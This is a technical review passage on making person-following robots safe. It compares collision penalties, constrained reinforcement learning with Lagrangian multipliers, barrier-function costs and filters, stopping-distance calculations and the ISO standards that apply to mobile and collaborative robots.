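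With the same rewards, a D of 300 steps and a c of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 15,000, or 1.5 million if c were 0.01. Two ways of moving near a person may differ only slightly in risk, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every situation. Even a large enough penalty only minimizes the probability of a collision, which may still be above zero. The proof covers tasks that end at a goal or in an unsafe state, so these figures are only a rough guide for a robot that keeps following until its user stops.

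Very large penalties also make training harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that they lengthened training in a small simulated maze with lava, where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. Knox and colleagues note that a policy drives so badly early in training that a heavy penalty can lead it to stop moving altogether. A person-following robot that learned to stay still would avoid hitting anyone but would lose the person it was tracking.

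Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the policy improves. Dewa did something similar with speed, training the robot with a low speed limit at first and gradually raising it. Another option is to limit the collision rate separately during training, so the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh collisions against tracking.

### Whether the penalty protects the person

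Vu and Liu's collision penalty depends on a map of obstacles built from laser scans. The robot gets −200 when something on the map is too close, even without contact. The scanner would normally detect the target too, and Vu and Liu write that the controller treats the person as an obstacle. They do not say whether the map used for the penalty during training included the person.

If the person was not on the map, the reward did nothing to discourage contact with them. The robot received the full +50 anywhere within 0.75 m, so it earned as much at 10 cm as at 70 cm. If the person was on the map, the robot could gain 50 points and lose 200 in the same step for being close to them. Vu and Liu give the penalty threshold on the map's own scale, with no equivalent in metres, so it is unclear at what distance the penalty would begin.

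The system protects the person mainly by limiting the positions the policy can choose and by using a safety filter. The policy can choose only points on the ellipse around the person, so it can't select a position on top of them. Vu and Liu added the filter, which is based on a control barrier function, because ordinary obstacle avoidance could still let the robot enter the person's intimate zone. It changes the controller's commands to keep the robot outside the ellipse.

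The complete system succeeded in 86% of 50 simulated trials, compared with 62% for an earlier follower trained by reinforcement learning. In a separate test of crowding, its success rate fell from 81% with five pedestrians to 26% with 20. These results include the effect of the filter, so they don't measure how safe the policy would be with only the penalty. Vu and Liu also count both collisions and long separations from the user as failures, and don't report how many of each occurred.

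## Training with separate limits on distance and collisions

A designer who adds a collision penalty to a following reward has to guess how large it should be, and the guess can be wrong. In *TRACE*, the penalty for a collision was five times the reward for one step in the following band, yet training with PPO raised the collision rate with distractors from 11.01% to 13.78%. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on an unwanted quantity, and the training program works out how heavily to penalize it.

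### Keeping reward and cost apart

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C₁] ≤ δ₁, E[C₂] ≤ δ₂, and so on

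R is the total reward in an episode, C₁ and C₂ are the total costs, δ₁ and δ₂ are their limits, and E means the average over many episodes. A policy whose average cost exceeds either limit is ruled out, regardless of its reward. Costs within the limits don't count against a policy, so the best policy will use its whole allowance if that helps it follow the person better.

### How training sets the weight

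The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. It gives each cost a weight called a multiplier, λ, and trains the policy to maximize R − λC. Unlike the weight in a summed reward, λ changes during training, in a repeated cycle:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Raise λ if the cost is above its limit, or lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero. The change is η × (average cost − δ), where η sets how fast λ moves.
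3. Update the policy using the new λ.

Suppose the limit is 3.6, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. In one situation, cutting between two pedestrians brings 1.2 more reward than the policy's average action, but also 2 more units of cost. The move's net advantage is 1.2 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.2, so training would make it more likely.

The first batch has an average cost of 5.6, which is 2 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.7. The net advantage becomes 1.2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2, and training now makes the move less likely. The second batch comes from a more cautious policy and has an average cost of 2.6, which is 1 below the limit, so λ falls to 0.6. The net advantage becomes 1.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so training makes the move neither more nor less likely.

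If the multiplier λ settles, the rest of training is much like using a weighted sum with a fixed weight, except that nobody had to find the weight by hand. But λ doesn't always settle, and *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists oscillating multipliers and sensitivity to settings among the method's known weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that adjusting the weight works better than fixing it. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared adjustable multipliers with several fixed penalties when training a VLA model to find and fetch household objects. The model trained with adjustable multipliers succeeded more often than any trained with a fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

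### Three costs for following in a crowd

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, used this method to train a robot to follow someone through a crowd. (They are not the group that made TrackWAM.) The reward depends only on how an episode turns out: success, a collision or target loss, which means that the robot is more than 5 m from the target. Three costs cover everything in between:

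- *Following*: the cost grows with the robot's distance from the target beyond 1 m, and is zero within 1 m.
- *People*: the cost grows with how far the robot intrudes into a safety region around a person. If it intrudes into several, only the deepest intrusion counts.
- *Obstacles*: the cost grows as the robot gets closer than 0.5 m to a wall or other fixed object.

The limits therefore apply to closeness. Collisions themselves still count only through the reward.

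The costs for people and obstacles have upper limits, but the cost for following the target must equal its limit. Gong and colleagues chose this because a robot that minimized its following cost would get too close to the target. The equality changes the second step of the cycle, because the multiplier for following can become negative. When the robot stays too close on average, the multiplier keeps falling until the policy is rewarded for extra distance.

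The safety regions grow when people become harder to predict. One region surrounds each person's current position with a fixed buffer. Others surround the positions where the software expects the person to be over the next few steps, assuming they keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The buffer around each expected position is an estimate of how wrong the prediction may be.

The software updates its estimate of the prediction error by comparing earlier predictions with where the person went. If the error was larger than the estimate, which counts as a miss, the estimate rises by γ(1 − α). Otherwise it falls by γα. The designer sets α to the acceptable share of misses, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 10%, a miss raises the estimate nine times as much as a hit lowers it, so the estimate settles at a level that about one error in ten exceeds. The software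 runs several estimators with different values of γ and chooses between them based on their past performance.

The policy receives these estimates as inputs, so it can also use them after training. But the estimates adjust only to errors that have already happened, so when a person who has walked steadily for ten seconds suddenly turns, the regions around them are still small.

### Results among 40 people

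Gong and colleagues trained and tested the policy in simulated rooms up to 20 m by 20 m, with randomly placed obstacles and 40 people including the target. The robot could move at up to 1.2 m/s in any direction. The bystanders had top speeds of 0.7 to 1.4 m/s and steered by a standard rule for avoiding one another. The table gives the results from 1,250 test episodes as percentages, except for the average distance to the target, which is in metres.

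| Controller | Success | Collisions, people | Collisions, obstacles | Target lost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 30.96 | 30.08 | 12.64 | 26.32 | 2.64 |
| HEIGHT | 52.32 | 21.44 | 13.28 | 12.96 | 2.19 |
| New network, one reward, no error estimates | 68.00 | 15.76 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 2.24 |
| New network, one reward | 71.60 | 12.80 | 7.92 | 7.68 | 2.28 |
| New network, separate limits | 78.08 | 10.72 | 5.44 | 5.76 | 2.35 |

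HEIGHT is an earlier learned policy for crowds, which Gong and colleagues retrained to follow. The last two rows are the fairest test of the limits because both versions use the same network and safety regions. One version combines everything into a single weighted reward, and the other has three separate limits. With the limits, success rose from 71.60% to 78.08% and collisions of all kinds fell from 20.72% to 16.16%.

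That is 202 episodes with a collision instead of 259, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in two tests of this size. The evidence about people is weaker, because collisions with them fell from 160 to 134 and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. These estimates account for chance variation between test episodes but not between training runs.

The network made a larger difference than the limits did. With the same reward and no error estimates, the network succeeded in 68.00% of episodes, compared with 52.32% for HEIGHT.

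Colliding in about one episode in six is still far too often for a robot among real people. This rate isn't directly comparable with those from EVT-Bench, which uses different scenes and its own definition of a collision.

### Moving a limit and doubling a weight

Gong and colleagues argue that limits also give the designer better control. To test this, they trained the policy with three pairs of limits. They also trained the single-reward version with three sets of weights: the original set, one with the weight for human safety doubled, and one with the weight for following doubled.

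| Setting | Collisions with people | Target lost | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: following 4.0, people 3.2 | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
| Limits: following 3.6, people 3.6 | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Limits: following 3.2, people 4.0 | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
| Original weights | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
| Human-safety weight doubled | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Following weight doubled | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

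The limits worked as intended. Allowing less intrusion and more distance made the robot stay farther back, hit fewer people and lose its target more often, and the opposite change had the opposite effects. The designer can choose among three settings that balance safety and following differently.

Changing the weights was much less useful. Doubling the human-safety weight reduced collisions with people from 12.88% to 12.80% of episodes, a difference of one episode in 1,250. Doubling the following weight left the average distance at 2.26 m, and the robot lost its target slightly more often and hit more people.

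The comparison is uneven, however, because Gong and colleagues always moved the two limits together, in opposite directions, but changed the weights one at a time. Their results show that moving both limits shifts the balance predictably, but not that each limit controls its own behaviour separately. The team also tried only two changes of weight, and other weights might have worked better.

Changing these two limits also affected collisions with obstacles, although the limit for obstacles stayed the same. The robot hit obstacles in 5.44% of episodes with the middle pair of limits and in 8.16% with the pair that favoured close following. The middle pair had the lowest overall collision rate, so the robot must have hit obstacles in at least 7.36% of episodes with the most cautious pair. These extra obstacle collisions probably offset some of the reduction in collisions with people.

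A following limit of 3.6 is a total cost over an episode, not a distance in metres. A designer who wants the robot to stay 2 m away still has to train a policy, measure the distance the robot keeps, and adjust the limit. Gong and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the limits as having "direct behavioral meaning".

### Unfamiliar crowds and a real robot

A policy may keep to its limits in the crowd it trained with and break them in another. Gong and colleagues tried theirs in four new settings:

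- a corridor 26 m long and 4.5 m wide, with 20 people walking in both directions
- a crowd in which 15% of people walked briskly, at 1.4 to 1.7 m/s
- a crowd whose members moved by a different rule, the social force model, which makes them change speed more sharply and bunch together
- an open space where people walked in groups

The table compares the version with limits to the one with a single weighted reward. All figures are percentages.

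| Setting | Success, limits | Success, one reward | Collisions, limits | Collisions, one reward | Target lost, limits | Target lost, one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 89.8 | 83.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Brisk walkers | 70.6 | 68.5 | 22.7 | 28.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Social force | 64.3 | 60.6 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Groups | 59.7 | 56.0 | 32.6 | 39.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |

In all four settings, the policy trained with separate limits had a higher success rate than the one trained with a single reward, though the difference among brisk walkers is small enough to be chance. In the corridor, its collision rate was about half as high. It also lost its target more often in three of the four settings, so part of its safety came from staying farther from the person.

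Among groups, collisions happened in 32.6% of episodes, three times the rate in the original crowd, and all of them were with people. The method could not correct this during the test because the multipliers respond to average costs only during training, and afterwards the robot runs only the finished policy. Tayal and Nambi found the same weakness in SafeVLA. When they changed the colours in a simulated navigation task, the average safety cost of a policy trained by that method rose from 14.6 to 22.6.

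Gong and colleagues also tested their policy on a ROSMASTER X3, a small robot whose wheels let it move sideways. It located people and obstacles with a laser scanner and completed 7 of 10 runs. They attribute the three failures to missed detections of moving obstacles, inaccurate estimates of where fixed obstacles ended, and a target who walked faster than the robot could drive. They write that the policy itself remained robust.

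This may be true, but anyone the robot failed to detect would still be at risk. The policy had learned to keep its costs low when its input included people's positions, and a limit in training can't make up for a person missing from that input. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since the result is compatible with rates from about 35% to 93%. No other controller ran on the robot, so the trial doesn't show whether the limits helped there.

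### Do the limits protect the person being followed?

The cost on following distance does little to keep the robot from getting too close to its target, because it is zero both at 0.9 m and at contact. Requiring the cost to equal its limit pushes the robot outward on average, but time spent too far away can offset time spent too close. A robot that stays 2.35 m from the target has an average excess of 1.35 m over the free distance. A robot that spends half its time at 3.7 m and the other half at 0.8 m, or touching the person, has the same average excess.

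The cost for people could fill this gap, but it isn't clear whether it includes the target. Gong and colleagues first describe it as a penalty for getting close to "other humans", and later as a measure of the risk of hitting "other pedestrians". Both phrases suggest that it covers only bystanders. However, they define the cost as the deepest intrusion into any of the safety regions around "each human", and they count the target as one of the humans in the scene.

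If they programmed what the definition says, the target has the same protection as everyone else. If they programmed what the descriptions say, no limit discourages the robot from crowding the person it follows, and only the reward for how the episode ends could do so. We can't tell which from the results, because they give a single collision rate for people and don't show how many of the people hit were targets. The logs that Lee and colleagues analysed have the same gap.

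A designer could remove the doubt by adding a fourth cost for closeness to the target, with its own upper limit. Its multiplier would push the robot away from the target while the multiplier for following pushed it closer, so the policy would have to find a distance that satisfied both limits. Separate figures for contact with the target and with bystanders would then show whether it had found one.

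### Why an average is not a guarantee

Even a limit that clearly covers the target applies only to the average cost per episode. A policy can meet a limit of 3.6 with a cost of 3.6 in every episode, or with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 36 in each of ten others, where someone may be hurt.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can meet its safety limit and still behave unsafely. Their costs count unsafe events such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that has gone out of view or knocking over fragile things. The hazards are objects and equipment, not people. The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost that an unconstrained version had reached. For the task of finding an object, the limit was about 2.3 per episode. The trained model stayed well within it but still averaged 1.85 per episode.

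Across three tasks, the constrained version's cumulative safety cost was on average 83.58% lower than the unconstrained version's, and its success rate was 3.85% higher. Its worst episodes were also much milder, with none above a cost of 10. When finding objects, a version that instead subtracted the safety costs from the reward had an average cost of 4.76 and succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 86.5% for the constrained version.

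A designer can tie the limit more closely to harm by setting the cost to 1 for an episode with contact and 0 for any other. A limit of 0.01 then allows contact in an average of one episode in 100. This is much easier to interpret than a total of intrusion depths, but it doesn't prevent any particular collision. It is also hard to train for, because a batch of 50 episodes will usually contain no contact, and the multiplier will then fall even if the policy is slightly over the limit.

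Tayal and Nambi's program learns to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. Training improves only the task reward when the program estimates that the robot can stay safe, and only safety otherwise. In a simulated navigation task, this method had a success rate of 54% and an average safety cost of 6.90, compared with 33% and 7.80 for using the same estimate as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The cost was still well above zero, so this method doesn't guarantee safety either.

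### Barrier conditions as training costs

Another remedy is to penalize the policy for approaching danger too quickly, even before it gets too close. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the TrackVLA group) did this for the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*. The robot follows speed commands and avoids obstacles and people, but doesn't track anyone.

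They start from a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive as long as the robot is safe. Here it is

h = distance to the nearest obstacle − minimum distance

Keeping h above zero would be enough for safety, but a robot moving fast could satisfy that until it was too late to stop. The barrier condition is therefore stricter:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Here γ is the largest share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step, and is unrelated to the γ in the crowd policy's error estimates. If γ is 0.1 and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a robot with 1 m of margin may approach at up to 1 m/s, but one with 0.2 m left may approach at only 0.2 m/s. In a person-following robot, such a cost would discourage rushing to catch up with a target who might stop.

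Control barrier functions normally correct a robot's commands while it is running. Wang and colleagues instead use them during training, treating the size of any violation as a cost with a limit of zero. Their algorithm, P3O, is a variant of PPO that subtracts a penalty whenever a cost is over its limit. The designer still has to choose the weight of this penalty, which involves some guesswork.

Three policies each made ten runs over a 6 m course with randomly placed obstacles. The policy with an ordinary proximity penalty in its reward spent 1.7 seconds within 0.6 m of an obstacle, compared with 1.2 seconds for a policy trained with P3O and 0.8 seconds for the full method. In a separate test among moving figures, they succeeded in 56%, 70% and 86% of 30 trials, respectively. The full method did worse than the simpler P3O policy at passing under a low obstacle, succeeding in 83% of trials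 compared with 90%.

Wang and colleagues credit the barrier condition for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. They define the simpler P3O policy as the full method without its rewards for comfortable movement, yet attribute its worse results to a cost that depended only on distance. The comfort rewards also penalize moving quickly towards an obstacle, so they could have produced the same wider turns.

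The 0.8 seconds matter more for whether training can guarantee a safe distance. A limit of zero on a cost that can't be negative should rule out every violation, because a single positive cost would raise the average above zero. The trained robot still came too close because training only approximates the best policy and nothing checked the robot's commands afterwards.

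## Stopping distance and protective stops

One way to check a robot's commands while it is running is to stop it whenever someone gets too close. The distance that triggers the stop depends on how far the robot travels before it comes to rest.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

During the delay t before the brakes act, the robot keeps moving at its speed v and covers a distance of v·t. It then slows down at a steady rate a. Its average speed while braking is v/2 and braking takes v/a seconds, so it covers another v²/(2a):

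stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay before its brakes slow it at 1.0 m/s², covers 0.36 m during the delay and 0.72 m while braking, so it needs 1.08 m and 1.5 seconds to stop. If the person it is following is 1.5 m ahead and suddenly stands still, the robot stops 0.42 m behind them. If the person is 1 m ahead, the robot hits them at 0.4 m/s. At half the speed, the robot would need 0.36 m to stop, a third of the distance.

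Cosgun's robot follows at a distance of 0.9 m, and his speed map allows 1.5 m/s in open corridors. With the delay and brakes assumed here, a robot at that speed would need 1.58 m to stop. To stop within 0.9 m, it would have to brake two and a half times as hard.

### When the person turns back

Now suppose the person turns and walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s. They cover 2.1 m in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the gap has to be at least 1.08 + 2.1 = 3.18 m. That is just beyond TrackVLA's following band, which ends at 3 m, and well beyond the distance at which most people feel comfortable with a robot. At a gap of 1.5 m, the two would collide after about 0.6 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.9 m/s.

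This case is pessimistic because nobody reverses direction instantly. If the person took 0.7 seconds to turn and the robot reacted as soon as they stopped, they would walk only 1.12 m before the robot came to rest, and a gap of 2.2 m would be enough. Brakes twice as strong would reduce the original 3.18 m gap to 1.98 m. Both reduced gaps fit within the following band but are longer than the 1.5 m at which many robots follow.

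No gap is large enough to rule out contact, because a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped. A more realistic goal is for the robot to be stationary when contact occurs. The person may still trip or bruise a shin, but the robot's motion does not add to the impact.

Even to meet the weaker goal, the robot in the example needs the full 3.18 m if the person turns straight back, though 1.08 m is enough if they stand still. To follow more closely and still meet the goal, the robot has to move more slowly.

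### A zone that halts the robot

The simplest hard rule stops the robot when the target enters a zone around it. The FollowMe system (Rollo et al., 2023) is an early example. Its stop circle has a radius of 1.4 × v_max × t_exp, where v_max is the robot's top speed and t_exp is how long the robot keeps using an old estimate of the target's position.

The circle also sets FollowMe's following distance. The robot's destination is the target's position, so it drives towards the person until they are inside the circle, then cancels the destination and stops. Other people don't trigger this stop, because the navigation software treats them as obstacles and steers around them, or stops while it looks for another route. Ten people each led the robot along a set path through a laboratory, usually with no more than four others around, but Rollo and colleagues report only qualitative results from these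 runs.

The formula has no term for braking. This hardly matters at FollowMe's top speed of 0.3 m/s, where braking at 1.0 m/s² takes only 4.5 cm. It matters much more if a designer shortens t_exp to make the circle practical at walking speed. At 1.2 m/s with a t_exp of 0.3 seconds, the radius would be 0.5 m, less than half the robot's stopping distance.

A stop zone monitored by a laser scanner works without recognizing the target, because anything inside it stops the robot. The zone still has to be large enough for the robot's speed. The elder-care robot with a 50 cm stop zone could drive at 1 m/s, and a robot with the delay and brakes assumed here would need 80 cm to stop from that speed.

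A second zone can slow the robot before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes this arrangement for robot arms. The arm stops when someone enters an inner protective field and moves at its normal speed when nobody is in the surrounding warning field. Between the two boundaries, d₀ and d₁, its speed rises in a straight line:

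v = v_nom × (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

Here v_nom is the normal speed and d is the distance to the nearest person. On a person-following robot, this is the proportional rule with a speed cap and no reverse. If the boundaries are at 1 m and 2 m and the normal speed is 1.2 m/s, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s when the target is 1.5 m away. It can keep up with someone walking at 1.2 m/s only from 2 m or farther, so the warning field effectively sets the following distance.

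### The separation formula for industrial robots

Engineers who put robot arms near factory workers have a more complete formula. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and gives the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before it reaches a person:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains the terms as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) does and applies them to the robot from the earlier example. When the system doesn't measure a person's speed, the formula uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s.

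| Term | What it covers | Robot at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot is at rest | 2.40 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves during its delay | 0.36 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.72 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
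| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | Depends on the robot |

The first three terms alone add up to 3.48 m, and the person's walking accounts for more than two-thirds of that. Z_d can also be large on a robot with a single camera, because the robot may misjudge the distance to a child by half a metre or more.

The formula suits robot arms better because they stop quickly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before adding C and Z_d, for the UR10e, an industrial arm, with a top speed of 5 m/s and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds. This seems too low, because it allows only 5 cm for stopping, and an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm. Correcting for this gives 0.44 m, which is still only about an eighth of what the person-following robot needs.

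Engineers can also use the formula to find the highest safe speed at a given distance S, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·t)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·t − v_h

Here v_h is the person's approach speed, and C covers all sensing errors. With v_h at 1.6 m/s and no sensing errors, the robot from the example could drive at 0.26 m/s from 1 m away, 0.48 m/s from 1.5 m and 1.04 m/s from 3 m. It could not keep up with someone walking at 1.2 m/s anywhere in its following band.

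The robot can go faster if it measures the person's speed instead of assuming a worst-case value. When the person isn't approaching, v_h is zero and the limit at 1.5 m rises to 1.46 m/s, enough to follow most walkers. But this limit only allows for the person stopping. If they turn back, the robot will be going too fast to stop before they meet.

According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the delay in the formula must also be the longest that could occur, including the effect of hardware faults. An average such as LightNav-0's 357 ms per decision would not be enough. The paper's framework leaves out S_s because it aims to slow the arm without ever stopping it. Leaving out S_s for the example robot would remove 0.72 m that it needs.

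ISO/TS 15066 also allows power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch someone while it is moving. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how to calculate the speed limit from the robot's effective mass and how much force the relevant part of the body can take. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that halves its speed before contact carries a quarter of the energy. This approach could suit a light, padded robot that follows too closely to stop in time.

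### Which standards apply

The standard that applies depends mainly on where the robot works and whether the public can reach it. The table lists the standards as of mid-2026.

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cart that follows a warehouse worker | ISO 3691-4 | Published in 2023 |
| Robot that carries belongings for someone in a public place | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, replacement in final draft |
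| Arm mounted on a mobile robot in a factory | ISO 10218, for the arm only | Published in 2025 |
| Four-legged robot in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |

ISO (2025) put most of ISO/TS 15066 into the second part of ISO 10218, including the separation distance formula, which is in a binding annex. The standard excludes the movement of mobile platforms and any use where the public has access, so a designer of person-following robots can use the formula but can't claim that meeting it satisfies a standard for the robot's driving.

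The same standard sets reliability levels for safety functions such as a protective stop. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. Most robots now need performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A lower level, b, is enough for an arm of at most 10 kg that exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. These levels describe how often the stop itself fails, so a robot whose stop meets level d could still have a learned policy that often drives too close to the person.

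ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots and guided carts, but excludes trucks intended for public zones (ISO, 2023). *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the 2020 edition, which required a truck to stop before its rigid parts touched a stationary person. It explicitly excluded anyone who stepped into the truck's path or moved towards it. On the figures used here, a cart with a gap of 1.08 m could meet this requirement and still hit a worker who turned back.

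The 2020 edition also let trucks change the size of their detection zones with speed, direction and load. According to Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance*, a manufacturer can reduce the risk of collision by combining person detection, speed control and braking. The standard sets performance levels for such functions.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that handle objects for people. ISO (2014) defines one space where the robot makes a protective stop if a person enters, and another where it may take milder action, such as slowing down. The standard ties the limits on speed and force to the point where the risk becomes unacceptable, which depends on the robot's use. Designers have to assess the risks from wrong decisions by the robot and from people jumping in front of it. They also have to check whether standard data on how fast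 people approach machines fit their users, especially children and elderly people.

If a person-following robot's stopping space extended 3.48 m, the robot could never move while following at 1.5 m, because the person would always be inside that space.

The replacement will cover service robots more broadly. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) has separate clauses on braking, speed control, force control and object sensing, and an annex with an example test for braking distance. The draft excludes flying robots, so it wouldn't apply to a drone that follows and films someone. As of June 2026, the final draft was in ISO's approval phase and the 2014 edition was still current.

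ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, including four-legged ones. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. The draft excludes use outside industrial workplaces, so it won't cover a robot dog that follows its owner through a park.

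### What a protective stop costs

An unnecessary stop can make a robot lose its target even if it sets off again at once. Suppose the example robot is 1.5 m behind someone walking at 1.2 m/s when its scanner misidentifies a curtain as a person. The gap grows by 0.72 m while the robot brakes. If the robot then speeds up as quickly as it slowed down, the gap grows by another 0.72 m, to 2.94 m. A pause of a tenth of a second between braking and speeding up would take the target out of the following band. If 1.2 m/s is also the robot's top speed, it can't catch up until the person slows down.

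The pause may be much longer if the robot has a restart interlock, which keeps it from moving again until a set condition is met. If that condition is a button press, the person has to notice that the robot has stopped and walk back to it.

Frequent stops also make the robot's movement jerky. Cosgun compared two rules for a robot that leads a person to a destination. The first had the robot drive at a fixed top speed while the person was within 1.7 m and stop whenever they fell farther behind. The second had it change speed gradually with distance. The stop-or-go rule produced steeper accelerations during the first nine seconds, and the robot matched the person's speed less well afterwards. *An Improved Autonomous Emergency Braking Algorithm for AGVs* uses three zones along a guided vehicle's predicted path to smooth its stops. The vehicle slows down for an obstacle in the farthest zone,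 comes gradually to a halt for one in the middle zone, and stops immediately for one in the nearest.

A stopped robot can also block the person it is protecting. If the person turns back in a narrow corridor, the robot halts in front of them. As they try to squeeze past, they stay inside its stop zone, which keeps the robot from moving out of the way. Letting it reverse would help, but only if it can detect people behind it.

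Stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that has to balance. A wheeled base can usually cut power to its motors and stay put, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. A four-legged robot may also collapse if it loses power in mid-stride. A balancing robot therefore has to keep its motors running until it reaches a stable position, which takes time and adds to the distance it needs to stop.

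*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) discusses a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor doesn't provide the guarantee that safety certification requires, because it gives only a probability that the stop will work.

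## Filters that correct the learned command

A safety filter checks each command the policy proposes against a stated safety condition before the command reaches the motors. A command that meets the condition goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition, so a proposed speed of 1.2 m/s might become 0.7 m/s. A protective stop, by contrast, replaces the policy's command with zero, even when a slightly lower speed would have been safe.

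The filter finds this command by solving a small optimization problem at every step:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² over all commands u that meet the safety condition

Here u_policy is the policy's command, and the squared difference measures how far the filter's command is from it. The filter uses only the policy's output, so a designer can add a filter to an existing model without retraining the model.

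### The barrier condition

Most of these filters take their safety condition from a control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state, and for which the robot always has at least one available command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, h never drops below zero. Wang and colleagues used a step-by-step version of this condition as a cost term in training their humanoid, whereas a filter enforces the condition while the robot runs.

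Suppose a robot is directly behind a person at distance d, and must not come closer than d_min. Let v_robot be its speed towards the person and v_person the person's speed away from it. Then

h = d − d_min

dh/dt = v_person − v_robot

Putting both into the condition and rearranging gives a speed limit:

v_robot ≤ v_person + α(d − d_min)

With d = 1.5 m, d_min = 0.8 m and α = 1 per second, the last term is 0.7 m/s. The limit then depends on what the person does:

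| The person | v_person | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Walks away at 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s | Drive forward at up to 1.9 m/s |
| Stands still | 0 | Drive forward at up to 0.7 m/s |
| Walks towards the robot at 1.0 m/s | −1.0 m/s | Back away at 0.3 m/s or faster |

If the person stands still and the robot drives at its limit, the gap shrinks to 1.06 m after one second and 0.89 m after two. It keeps approaching 0.8 m without reaching it. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With α = 2, the robot could drive at 1.4 m/s from the same starting distance.

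The right-hand side is the proportional rule with the person's speed added, much like the controller of *BUDD-e*. The filter uses it only as an upper limit, so the policy still sets how far back the robot stays. The robot can match a walking person's speed at any distance above 0.8 m. The separation formula for industrial robots would limit the robot to 0.48 m/s at 1.5 m, because it assumes the person may be walking towards the robot.

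### Brakes, walls and range errors

The speed limit can drop faster than the robot can slow down. Suppose the robot and the person are both moving at 1.2 m/s, 1.5 m apart, and the person stops. The limit drops at once from 1.9 to 0.7 m/s. With the delay and brakes assumed in the previous section, the robot comes to rest 0.42 m from the person, 0.38 m closer than the minimum distance, even if the filter calculates the right speed throughout.

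Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can I join you?*, deal with this by filtering acceleration instead of speed. They simulated groups of humanoid robots that move aside when another robot joins or passes through. Acceleration doesn't change the distance between two robots immediately, so their filter applies the barrier condition twice. For a person who is standing still, the straight-line version is

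a_robot ≤ −(α₁ + α₂)v_robot + α₁α₂(d − d_min)

With both constants at 1 per second, the robot in the example would have to decelerate at 1.7 m/s² or more, but it can brake at no more than 1.0 m/s², so no available command meets the condition. The guarantee also requires the robot to start within the original speed limit, which is 0.7 m/s when the person is stationary, and this robot was already moving at 1.2 m/s.

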